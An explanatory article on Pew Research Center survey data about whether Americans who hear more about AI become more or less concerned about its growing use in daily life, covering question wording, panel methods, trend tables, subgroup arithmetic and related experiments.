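# Pew Research Center's polling on whether hearing more about AI makes Americans more concerned

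## What Pew asks and how awareness and concern have moved

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, found that more US adults had heard a lot about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023 than in 2022, and that more were mainly concerned about its growing use in daily life. In the same surveys, though, adults who had heard a lot were less concerned than those who had heard a little.

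Since November 2021, Pew has asked Americans how concerned they are about AI, and since December 2022 it has also asked how much they have heard about it. The results don't directly show whether hearing more changes people's concern, because Pew recorded what people said they had heard and how they felt rather than running an experiment in which some people heard more than others. The national totals through 2023 could suggest that hearing about AI makes people worry, while comparisons between groups within one survey could suggest that familiarity calms them. How well the data support either reading depends on the wording of the questions and on which results Pew has published.

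### The two questions

The question on concern, as it appears in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the results sheet for June 2026, asks people how they feel overall about the increased use of AI in daily life. Respondents choose between "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" and "equally concerned and excited". Pew rotates the first two answers and keeps the mixed one last. It doesn't offer a "not sure" option, and at most 2% of people have given no answer. Pew describes people who pick "more concerned than excited" as mostly concerned, and their share is the figure for concern.

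Pew currently measures awareness by asking, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Respondents choose "a lot", "a little" or "nothing at all", and decide for themselves how much is a lot. Their answers are self-reports rather than a test of knowledge, but Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, found that people who said they had heard more also did better on a short quiz about everyday uses of AI.

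Pew does not ask what people heard about AI or who told them, so someone who has seen a dozen chatbot advertisements and someone who has read a dozen articles about job losses can both truthfully answer "a lot". The concern question measures the balance between concern and excitement, not the strength of either. Someone with mild misgivings and no enthusiasm gives the same answer as someone who lies awake over AI, and a person in the mixed group whose worry and excitement both double stays there. The share of people who say they are more concerned than excited can therefore rise because excitement fades, without anyone becoming more worried.

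Pew's question also doesn't mention catastrophe. Answers to a separate question give some idea of what people do have in mind. In June 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*) asked people to rate the risks of AI for society, and the 57% of adults who rated them as high then explained why in their own words. Of this group, 27% said AI would erode human abilities and connections, the most common reason. Another 18% mentioned the accuracy of information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other malicious uses. The answers about control come closest to a fear of disaster, but the one Pew quotes is largely about regulation falling behind the technology. A rise in concern about AI in daily life is therefore poor evidence of a rise in fear of catastrophe.

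It is also unclear what respondents mean by "AI." In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Pew had never asked this before, so no one can check whether respondents in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, were thinking of the same things.

Pew has changed the wording of each question once:

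- **Concern, after 2021.** In November 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and defined them in the same question. From December 2022 it asked simply about "artificial intelligence (AI)".
- **Awareness, in 2026.** Until then Pew had introduced the question with a sentence describing AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", with speech and picture recognition as examples. The sentence was still in place in the June 2025 results from Pew Research Center (2025). In February 2026 it was gone.

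The introductory sentence may also have affected answers about concern. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023), the results sheet for August 2023, the concern question comes straight after the awareness question, so people had just read a rather tame description of AI when they reported their feelings. The December 2022 sheet has the same order, so the description cannot explain the jump in concern between those two surveys.

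### The American Trends Panel

All the US figures come from the American Trends Panel, a group of adults who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. Pew calls each survey of the panel a wave. It recruited the first members by telephone between 2014 and 2017 and has recruited by post since August 2018, drawing a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address file. That file covers between 90% and 98% of the population.

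For the February 2026 wave, 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited joined the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 87% of the members it sampled took part. Multiplying these gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, compared with 4% in December 2022.

To correct for people who drop out, Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the adult population on age, gender, education, race, party, religion, frequency of internet use and several other traits, but not on interest in technology. People willing to answer surveys for years may well follow the news more closely than other adults, in which case Pew's figures for awareness would be somewhat too high. This bias should affect the trend less than the level, as long as it stays about the same from wave to wave.

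Pew interviewed 11,004 people in December 2022, 11,201 in August 2023, between 5,000 and 5,500 in each of the next three waves with AI figures, and 3,488 in June 2026. The margin of sampling error at the 95% confidence level was plus or minus 1.4 percentage points in December 2022, 1.6 points in the waves of about 5,000, and 1.8 points in June 2026. The difference between two waves has a wider margin than either wave alone. For independent samples, that margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so for June 2025 and June 2026 it is √(1.6² + 1.8²), or about 2.4 points. This calculation is approximate because some panel members may have answered in both waves.

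Until June 2024 every panel member answered online, and Pew lent tablets to people without internet at home. Since then some members have answered a live interviewer by telephone. They made up 189 of the 5,119 respondents in February 2026, a little under 4%. If telephone answers differed from online answers by as much as 25 points, they would move the national figure by about one point, or somewhat more if Pew weights them more heavily.

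### The national figures since 2021

The table gives percentages of all US adults. The concern figures come from Pew's June 2026 results sheet, and the awareness figures come from Gottfried and colleagues. A dash means Pew has published no figure for that date.

| Wave | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
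| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | – | – | – |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 26 | 59 | 15 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 33 | 56 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 40 | 53 | 6 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 48 | 5 |
| February 2026 | – | – | – | 48 | 48 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | – | – | – |

Concern has changed substantially only once, rising 14 points in the eight months to August 2023. Alec Tyson, then an associate director of research at Pew, described the rise to TechNewsWorld as "a notable shift in public opinion". Over the same period, the mixed answer lost 10 points and "more excited" lost 5. These are net changes, so individuals may have switched between answers in any direction. Concern has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and sampling error could explain all the differences among those waves.

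Pew changed the question's wording after 2021, and concern barely moved, going from 37% to 38%. Excitement fell from 18% to 15%, and it is unclear whether people had become slightly less excited or were responding to the new wording.

Awareness has changed more steadily than concern. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI grew by 7 points from each wave to the next between December 2022 and June 2025, then by 1 point to February 2026. That last increase is within the margin of error, and Pew dropped the introductory sentence in the same wave, so awareness may have levelled off or the new wording may have hidden a further rise. The share who had heard nothing at all fell from 15% to 3%.

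People can hear more about AI without using it more, or at least without noticing that they do. In the 2025 report by Kennedy and colleagues, the share of adults who thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day was 27% in both December 2022 and August 2024. Over the same period, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 40%.

Awareness and concern rose together over only one interval. From August 2023 to June 2025, awareness rose another 14 points, twice as much as in the months when concern jumped, while concern fell 2 points. Something may have offset the effect of greater awareness, but if each newly aware person had simply added to the concerned share, concern would now be well above its summer 2023 level.

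Results from other countries are another reason not to infer concern from awareness. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked people in 25 countries both questions. The United States tied with Italy for the highest concern, at 50% against a median of 34%, and was also above the median for awareness. In Japan, a larger share than in the United States had heard a lot (53%), but only 28% were mostly concerned.

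### Which waves break the answers down by awareness

National totals cannot reveal whether the people who have heard a lot are the ones who are concerned. That takes separate figures for each awareness group, and Pew has published few of them:

- **December 2022 and August 2023:** concern by amount heard. Both sets of figures are in Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, a short article on the August wave, when 47% of those who had heard a lot were mostly concerned, against 58% of those who had heard a little. Pew's original report on the December wave had split concern by quiz score instead.
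- **February 2026:** the effect that people expect AI to have over the next 20 years, on society and on themselves, by amount heard. This is a forecast and not a feeling, so it cannot extend the earlier figures on concern. The group who had heard nothing at all had only 127 members, with a margin of error of 10 points either way.

The figures for concern by awareness have a gap between these dates. For August 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compare concern between the public and AI experts and between women (55%) and men (46%), but their discussion of concern has no figures by how much people have heard about AI. For June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues split concern by gender, race, age, education, party and how often people interact with AI, but not by awareness. Poushter and colleagues, who used the same June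 2025 wave for their American figures, found that in many of the countries excitement was more common among people who had heard a lot. They give South Korea as the example but no figure for the United States.

Pew has the data for the missing breakdowns but has not published them. In each of its August 2024 and June 2025 surveys, it asked the same respondents about awareness and concern, so anyone with the individual answers could calculate concern for each awareness group.

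The published figures for 2026 do not allow even that, because the 48% who had heard a lot come from the February wave and the 52% who were mostly concerned come from the June wave. With shares of that size, the overlap could be anything from nobody to everyone who had heard a lot. Pew had the same problem in its 25-country study. It had asked Americans about trust in regulators in March 2025 and about awareness and concern in June, so it left the United States out of some comparisons. The results sheet for June 2026 marks several questions as held back, so Pew may still publish a figure for awareness from that wave.

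## The case that concern grows as people hear more

Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans mostly concerned about AI rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, and that it rose more than that both among people who had heard a lot about AI and among those who had heard a little. Among those who had heard a lot, the share mostly concerned rose from 31% to 47%, while the share mostly excited fell from 23% to 15%. Among those who had heard a little, the share mostly concerned rose 19 points to 58%, and 8% were mostly excited in August.

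Sampling error can't explain changes of this size. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023), which covers the August wave, gives a margin of error of 2.4 points for the 4,140 people who had heard a lot and 1.9 points for the 6,250 who had heard a little.

### Who reads the figures as cause and effect

Pew did not say what caused the rise in concern. It wrote only that the rise had "taken place alongside growing public awareness". Pew compared everyone who said in December 2022 that they had heard "a lot" about AI with the larger group who said so in August, and the August group was 16 points more likely to be mostly concerned. Its article describes people who have heard a lot as more likely to be mostly concerned "than they were in December 2022", which is easy to misread as a change among the same people.

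Some press coverage went further. TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It* put the findings under the heading "Familiarity Breeds Concern". Valuetainment's *Artificial intelligence concerns are growing for Americans* said that more than half of the public "are worried by what they've learned", although Pew had not asked people what they had learned.

The analysts TechNewsWorld interviewed blamed the slant of the news more than the amount of it. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, said Americans were concerned because they mostly saw negative headlines. Rob Enderle, who runs an advisory firm, said articles about risks draw more readers than articles about benefits. Castro also said that concern about a technology typically fades as people get to know it, and suggested that AI was an exception because the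 technology people call AI had changed. Neither argued that hearing more about AI makes people worry regardless of what they hear. The causal view is therefore an inference from awareness and concern rising together, and no named group argues for it.

Hearing more about AI could raise national concern in two ways. People might move from having heard "a little" to having heard "a lot" and take on the outlook of the group they join. Or they might hear more and worry more without changing their answer about how much they have heard. Pew's figures allow a fairly good test of the first possibility.

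### What the growth in awareness contributed

People who had heard a lot about AI were initially the less concerned group, the opposite of what we would expect if the first explanation were right. Growth in that group should therefore have lowered the national concern figure slightly. Calculating the size of that effect requires the concern rate for all three awareness groups. Pew did not publish the rate for people who had heard nothing at all, but it can be calculated from the other numbers.

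The December rate for "a little" is 58 minus 19, or 39%, a figure that America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise* also gives. National concern was 38%, and it has to equal the average of the three groups, each weighted by its size. Writing *n* for the missing rate:

0.26 × 31 + 0.59 × 39 + 0.15 × *n* = 38

The first two terms add up to 31.1, which leaves 6.9 for the third, so *n* is about 46%. This figure is rough because Pew rounds its percentages to whole numbers, and dividing by 0.15 magnifies any rounding error almost sevenfold. If all the rounding errors went in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 40% or as high as 53%.

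The same method gives a rate between 35% and 40% for August, depending on how one treats the 1% of adults missing from the rounded shares. The table shows each group's share of adults and the percentage of that group who were mostly concerned.

| Heard about AI | Share of adults, December 2022 | Concerned, December 2022 | Share of adults, August 2023 | Concerned, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
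| A lot | 26 | 31 | 33 | 47 |
| A little | 59 | 39 | 56 | 58 |
| Nothing at all | 15 | about 46 (implied) | 10 | about 35–40 (implied) |
| All adults | – | 38 | – | 52 |

Now suppose that awareness had risen exactly as it did but that concern in each group had stayed at its December level. National concern in August would have been

0.33 × 31 + 0.56 × 39 + 0.10 × 46 = 36.7

or about 37% once the shares, which add up to 99, are scaled to 100. The real figure was 52%. By this calculation the composition effect was about minus 1 point. Rounding could make it anything from about minus 0.5 to minus 1.5, but could not make it positive.

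The reverse calculation keeps awareness at its December level and moves concern in each group to its August level. This gives national concern of about 52%, the same as the actual August figure, so the composition effect is close to zero. By either calculation, nearly all of the rise came from changes within groups, and most of it came from the largest group. Concern rose 19 points among the 59% of adults who had heard a little, which added 11 points to the national figure.

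Concern rose steeply in both groups that had heard something about AI but apparently not among people who had heard nothing, which offers some support for the idea that hearing about AI makes people more concerned. But the August estimate for the group that had heard nothing is even less certain than the December one, because rounding could shift it by 10 points or more and it rests on 789 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. The group had also shrunk by a third, and the people who left it, having heard something about AI in the meantime, may have been more worried than those who stayed.

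The arithmetic doesn't count against the second explanation either, because "a lot" has no upper limit. Someone who had read five articles about AI by December 2022 and fifty by the following August could have answered "a lot" both times, and any effect of the additional forty-five would appear as a change within that group.

### Whether newcomers explain the rise among the most aware

The group that had heard a lot about AI grew from 26% to 33% of adults, but newcomers alone cannot explain its rise in concern if the original members felt as they had before.

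In August, 47% of the 33% of adults who had heard a lot about AI were mostly concerned, which is 15.51% of all adults. If the original 26% had all stayed in the group, and 31% of them were still concerned, they would account for 8.06%. The remaining 7.45% would have to come from the newcomers, who made up only 7% of adults, so about 106% of them would have had to be concerned, which is impossible. Even with every figure rounded in the direction most favorable to the idea that newcomers alone explain the rise, 94% of them would have had to be concerned. That is far above the 58% found among people who had heard a little, the group most newcomers presumably came from.

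So either some of the people who first said they had heard "a lot" about AI became more concerned, or many of them stopped giving that answer. Someone who felt well informed in December might have felt less so by August, when so many others were talking about AI, and switched from "a lot" to "a little" without having forgotten anything.

Such switching could change the figures for each group but not produce the national rise. If people had changed only their answer about awareness and kept their feelings about AI, national concern would have stayed at 38%. Changes in the panel's membership can't explain the rise either, so a large number of people must have changed their minds about AI. Only 571 of the panel's active members in August had joined since December, and they made up at most about 5% of the survey's respondents.

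### Whether the same people can be followed

Pew's public data would show who they were. Pew's *Codebook and Instructions for Working with American Trends Panel Data* (2018) explains that each respondent has an identifier, QKEY, which can link that person's answers across waves. Pew's *American Trends Panel Datasets* lists the files for December 2022, August 2023 and August 2024 as publicly available. The August 2023 file is easy to overlook because its listed topic is spirituality and non-religion, but its catalogue record confirms that it also covers views about AI.

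The overlap between the first two waves is large because Pew invited every active panel member to both. In December, according to Kennedy and colleagues, 11,004 of 12,448 members responded, so 1,444 did not. In August, 11,201 responded, at least 10,630 of whom had already been members in December. Even if all 1,444 December nonrespondents answered in August, at least 9,186 people must have taken both surveys, assuming Pew did not readmit anyone who had left the panel. Pew Research Center (2019) lists tracking the same people over time as one benefit of a panel.

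An analyst could therefore take everyone who had heard "a little" in December, separate those who had moved to "a lot" by August from those who had not, and see whose concern rose more. If hearing more causes concern, the rise should be larger among those who moved up, and the causal claim would be doubtful if it were not. A larger rise would not prove the claim, because someone who becomes worried about AI may start reading about it, and two surveys eight months apart can't show which came first.

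Pew generally supplies weights for one wave at a time and advises caution in using them across several. An analyst tracking the same people across two waves would have to adjust for those who answered only once, who may differ from those who answered both times.

### Awareness kept rising after concern stopped

The claim that hearing more about AI makes Americans more concerned has the least support after August 2023. Concern then stayed between 50% and 52%, while the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 48% by February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The title of Pew Research Center's chart, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, suggests a steady climb that did not continue through this period.

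National concern since August 2023 has been roughly what it would be if concern within each awareness group had stopped changing. Applying the August 2023 rates to the awareness shares of August 2024, June 2025 and February 2026 gives national concern of about 52% each time, and Pew's own figures stayed within about 2 points of that. The estimate holds steady because growth in the less concerned "a lot" group lowers it a little, while the shrinking of the "nothing at all" group raises it again. The match doesn't prove that the rates stayed the same, since concern could have risen in one group and fallen in another. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern among young adults was still rising in 2026, even though the national figure was flat.

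In June 2026, 37% of adults were still equally concerned and excited and 9% were mostly excited, so concern had plenty of room to rise. This counts against one possible defense of the causal reading, that concern had reached a ceiling.

A more plausible defence is that hearing more about AI has diminishing returns. The first wave of news about chatbots may have changed many minds, and later coverage may have changed few. That would fit the figures, but it would also considerably limit the claim, which would then rest on a single eight-month interval.

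### What people heard

Another reply is that the content of the news matters more than its amount. On this view, concern jumped in 2023 because the news that year was alarming, and levelled off as later coverage became more mixed or more familiar.

Alarming news about AI did appear between the two waves. ChatGPT came out shortly before the December survey but spread mostly afterwards. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July the White House announced that seven leading developers had agreed to safety guidelines, as Fox News' *Artificial intelligence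 helping companies set retail prices* mentions.

Even the backlash against warnings of an AI doomsday was about risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public arena handles extreme risks, describes how the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about such a doomsday because AI was already doing harm. A reader who followed both sides of that dispute would have come across few arguments for being excited about AI.

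Pew took no measurements between December and August, so its data can't show which of these events mattered, if any did. ChatGPT might also have raised awareness because it was impossible to miss, and separately raised concern because it was unsettling to use. In that case the two would have risen together even if news coverage didn't affect how anyone felt. Unless someone measures the tone of the news independently, the argument about content can explain any result, since anyone making it can attribute a rise in concern to bad news and a plateau to better news.

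Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

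The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up a step. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

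The same headlines had weaker effects on other worries. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 points in the third, where the increase was not significant after correction. Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had seen.

These results partly support the argument about content. A few headlines can change what people believe about AI, most clearly on the subject of the headlines. But the experiments didn't use Pew's question, and their clearest effect was on beliefs about catastrophe, which Pew's question doesn't mention. The second study did ask about feelings toward AI, which is closer to what Pew measures, but the article focuses on how capable people think AI is of causing various outcomes, and how likely and how serious they think those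 outcomes would be. Participants in 2024 had also lived through more than a year of heavy AI coverage, so five more headlines may have affected them less than they would have affected someone in early 2023.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that concern about AI rises when people hear about harms close to daily life, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this argument. Because they were looking for messages that would mobilise people, the study is better evidence of which warnings work than of how people respond to the ordinary mix of good and bad news they have in mind when they tell Pew they have heard "a lot" about AI.

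## The case that people who hear more are less concerned

Within a single survey, Americans who know more about AI, or have heard more about it, are usually less concerned about its growing use in daily life. Pew's awareness quiz of December 2022 is useful evidence of this because it tested what people could recognise rather than relying on their own sense of how much they had heard.

### The awareness quiz

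In their 2023 report, Kennedy and colleagues describe six multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and a "not sure" option. On the easiest, 68% correctly picked a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep as the use of AI, rather than a thermometer, an at-home COVID-19 test or a pulse oximeter. On the hardest, 51% knew that email services use AI to sort out spam. The other four covered customer service chatbots, product recommendations, music playlists and security cameras that recognise faces.

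People with higher scores were less concerned and more excited. All figures are percentages.

| Correct answers | Share of adults | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 30 | 31 | 47 | 21 |
| Three to five | 38 | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Two or fewer | 31 | 42 | 43 | 12 |

The main difference in concern is between people with perfect scores and everyone else. Each group had between 3,000 and 4,500 members, so sampling error could explain the 3-point difference between the two lower-scoring groups. Even people with perfect scores were more often concerned than excited.

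Concern followed almost the same pattern by self-reported awareness in the same survey, at 31% among people who had heard a lot about AI and 39% among those who had heard a little. The two measures are related, since 47% of people who had heard a lot got all six answers right, compared with 29% of those who had heard a little and 4% of those who had heard nothing.

The people who had heard a lot about AI and the people with perfect scores were quite different groups. The group that had heard a little was more than twice as large as the group that had heard a lot, so it supplied more than half of the perfect scores (29% of 59%, or about 17% of all adults, against 47% of 26%, or about 12%). Concern was lower among the more aware on both measures, so the link is unlikely to come only from how people interpret "a lot".

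The quiz covered mostly mundane uses of AI, and none of the questions was about job losses or faked videos. Someone who associates AI with spam filters and playlists may worry less about its wider use than someone who associates it with robots. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether learning about the risks of AI would make people calmer.

### People who interact with AI often

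The gap is wider when Pew groups people by how often they think they interact with AI. In June 2025, 42% of those who said they interacted with it at least several times a day were mostly concerned, compared with 45% of the middle group and 62% of the group that interacted with it least (Kennedy et al., 2025). The shares who were mostly excited were 16%, 13% and 4%, respectively. The 20-point gap in concern between the first and last groups is twice the gap between men and women in the same survey.

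Pew asked people how often they think they interact with AI, which depends partly on whether they notice it. In the December 2022 survey, 44% of people with perfect quiz scores said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12% of those with two or fewer correct answers. Some of that difference must come from how much people use AI, but people who know that spam filters rely on AI can also count interactions that others miss.

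If interacting with AI made people less concerned, national concern should fall as use spreads. Between June 2025 and February 2026, the share of adults interacting with AI at least several times a day rose from 31% to 36%, and the share in the group that interacts with it least often fell from 38% to 34%. If concern within each group had stayed at its June 2025 level, these shifts would have lowered national concern by about 1 point. Instead, it rose from 50% to 52% by June 2026. The difference between the expected and actual change is barely larger than sampling error, so it is at most weak evidence against the idea that use reduces concern.

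### Other countries

Pew found a similar pattern outside the United States. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a chapter of a 25-country report, found that in many of the countries, people who had heard more about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. The chapter gives figures only for South Korea, where 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

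This finding is about excitement, and higher excitement does not necessarily mean lower concern. In South Korea, 61% of adults were equally concerned and excited, so the additional excited people could mostly be those who would otherwise have given that mixed answer. South Korea also had the lowest concern of the 25 countries, at 16%, so it is a poor guide to the United States. In a few countries, people who had heard less about AI were less likely to answer the question, which could distort the comparison.

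The pattern within countries does not hold between them. In Germany, 51% of adults had heard a lot about AI and 29% were mostly concerned, while in Brazil 22% had heard a lot and 48% were mostly concerned. These two countries fit the idea that greater awareness goes with less concern, but India had low awareness (14%) and low concern (19%), according to the full report by Poushter and colleagues.

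### AI experts

The largest gap is between the public and people who work on AI. In 2024, McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, found through lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among these experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, the figures were 11% and 51%. In both groups, 38% were equally excited and concerned.

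Only 12% of the experts Pew identified completed the survey, and Pew did not weight their answers, so the figures describe only those who took part. Of these, 74% were men, and 53% of the men were mostly excited, compared with 30% of the women. This imbalance explains little of the gap with the public, because if half the experts had been women, about 42% would still have been mostly excited and 18% mostly concerned.

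A more serious problem is that experts chose their field. People who expect AI to do more harm than good are less likely to spend years working on it, and experts' careers depend on it. Experts at universities were somewhat less excited than those at private companies (45% versus 54%), but academics have a stake in AI too. The survey can't separate the effect of knowing a lot about AI from the outlook that led people to study it.

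The experts were much less likely than the public to be highly concerned about job losses (25% against 56%) and about people losing touch with one another (37% against 57%). But they were about as likely to be highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%), and equally likely to be highly concerned about biased decisions (55% each). If expertise does change attitudes, it seems to affect some worries far more than others.

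### What people expected in February 2026

Pew's latest figures broken down by awareness of AI are from February 2026 and cover Americans' forecasts of AI's impact over the next 20 years. The table shows these results, from Gottfried and colleagues, as percentages of each awareness group.

| Expected impact | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On society** | | | |
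| Positive | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Equally positive and negative | 32 | 31 | 14 |
| Negative | 39 | 41 | 25 |
| Not sure | 8 | 16 | 50 |
| **On them personally** | | | |
| Positive | 29 | 17 | 8 |
| Equally positive and negative | 28 | 27 | 19 |
| Negative | 31 | 31 | 17 |
| Not sure | 12 | 24 | 53 |

People who had heard a lot about AI were about as pessimistic as those who had heard a little, but they were more often optimistic, especially about their own lives, and about half as likely to be unsure. Each group had roughly 2,500 members, so the margin of error is about 2.2 points for each group and about 3 points for the difference between them. The 2-point difference in pessimism about society is within that margin, but the 7- and 12-point differences in optimism are well outside it.

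The people who had heard nothing at all were the least pessimistic, which seems to contradict the view that awareness goes with less worry. This group has a wide margin of error because, after weighting, its 127 people provide only about as much precision as a simple random sample of 97. Even so, the 16-point difference in pessimism about society between them and people who had heard a little is probably real. The difference may reflect a lack of opinions more than optimism, since half of those who had heard nothing were unsure and only 10% expected a positive impact.

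People who had heard a lot about AI and people who had heard a little differ more when unsure respondents are left out. Of those who gave a view about society, 43% of people who had heard a lot expected AI to have a negative impact, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little. For the impact on their own lives, the figures were 35% and 41%. Whether this is the better comparison depends on how the unsure people would answer if pressed, and Pew didn't press them.

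The table's figures for August 2023 and February 2026 come from different questions, so they don't show that the gap in concern has closed. In August 2023, people who had heard a lot about AI were 11 points less likely to be mostly concerned than those who had heard a little. In February 2026, they were only 2 points less likely to predict that AI would harm society over 20 years. Someone can feel uneasy about AI in daily life now and still expect it to do more good than harm over that period.

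The answer options also differ. In February 2026, people could say they were unsure, but on the concern question they have to choose another answer or skip it. If everyone who was unsure about AI's impact on society had chosen the negative answer, the negative shares would have been 47% among people who had heard a lot and 57% among those who had heard a little, almost the same as the concern figures for August 2023. There is no evidence that unsure people would all answer that way, but the example shows that the two groups could differ in concern even when nearly equal shares of them give the negative answer.

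Pew also published no earlier breakdown of the 20-year question by how much people had heard about AI, so it is unknown whether the gap was ever larger. The same survey found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. Pew broke that result down by age, gender and race, but not by how much people had heard.

### Whether attitudes come first

A link between awareness and lower concern doesn't show that hearing about AI reassures people. Age and education could explain part of the link. Attitudes could also affect awareness, since people who like AI may seek out news about it and try new tools while people who dislike it stay away.

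There is good evidence that people's attitudes toward AI affect whether they use it. In February 2026, about half of adults did not use chatbots, and Gottfried and colleagues asked them why. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about how their personal information would be used for 54%, and distrust of the chatbots' accuracy for 45%. Not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason for only 29%. Two-thirds of non-users said they were not too likely or not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. These are people's own explanations, but they suggest that many non-users have chosen not to use chatbots and are not just unfamiliar with them.

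Hearing about AI is less voluntary than using it, since almost anyone who follows the news will come across it. But how much people hear still depends on their habits, which may reflect a taste for technology. In every country Pew surveyed, people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI, and they were also generally more likely to be excited about it. Time online might lead to both awareness and enthusiasm, or people who already enjoy technology might spend more time online.

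The gap in concern is larger where exposure is more a matter of choice, as one would expect if attitudes came before exposure. Concern differed by about 11 points between people with the highest and lowest quiz scores, by 20 points between those who interacted with AI most and least, and by 36 points between the public and the experts. But the gaps would also follow this order if familiarity reduced concern and deeper familiarity reduced it more.

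If enthusiasts were the first to hear a lot about AI, the group that has heard a lot should become more like everyone else as it grows, and the gap in concern should shrink. In 2023 the group grew and the gap widened from 8 points to 11. This is some evidence against a simple version of the objection, but worried people may also follow AI news closely, and one eight-month interval is too short to settle the question.

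### When knowing more goes with less enthusiasm

Research on consumers has found a link in the opposite direction. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (*Journal of Marketing*, 2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel combined cross-country data with six further studies and found that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it. People in four surveys had expected the reverse. Their explanation is that people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical, and so feel awe when it performs tasks that appear to require human qualities. Explaining how AI works could therefore make it less appealing.

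In one of the studies, 401 people recruited through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk took a 17-question test of AI knowledge. They also reported how often in the past six months they had used five kinds of AI tool: image generators, productivity tools, design services, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. People with lower scores reported using the tools more.

In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the data and confirmed the overall link, but found that it came mainly from tools other than writing assistants. For those other tools, the predicted chance that someone had never used them rose from 50% among people with very low knowledge to 82% among those with very high knowledge. For writing assistants it rose only from 27% to 35%, and the link was not statistically significant after adjusting for age, income and several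 other traits. It was significant with the original study's adjustments, so a real but weaker link is possible. The result is therefore least certain for chatbots, the type of AI Americans most often think of first.

Tully and colleagues found that differences in how much people feared AI's impact on humanity did not explain the link, so someone could be receptive to AI and still worry about where the technology is heading. The study therefore doesn't contradict Pew's finding that people with higher quiz scores were less concerned, but it casts doubt on the broader assumption that people become more receptive to AI as they learn about it.

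The two sets of results look harder to reconcile when it comes to AI use, because Pew's best-informed respondents reported interacting with AI more often, not less. Differences between the measures probably explain much of this. Pew's question can include AI that people never chose to use, such as email spam filters, and well-informed people are better at spotting it. The marketing study covered only tools that people had to decide to use.

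## How age, education and party bear on the link

People who have heard a lot about AI are younger, better educated and more often male than people who have heard a little. In at least some of Pew's surveys, each of these traits has also been associated with lower concern. Any of them could therefore be a confounder, making it look as if hearing about AI reassures people even if it has no effect. If young people heard more about AI and worried less because of their age, the group that had heard a lot would be less concerned because it contained more young people. A confounder can also hide a link, for example if the people who hear the most about AI have some other reason to worry.

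A direct check would compare people of the same age, education or party who have heard different amounts about AI. Pew's reports break down awareness and concern by group, but they don't show how concern varies with awareness within a group. No published analysis of Pew's data appears to make this comparison using statistical controls either. Gottfried and colleagues use controls for another purpose, and report that Asian adults' heavier chatbot use and greater optimism about AI persist after accounting for gender, age, income and education.

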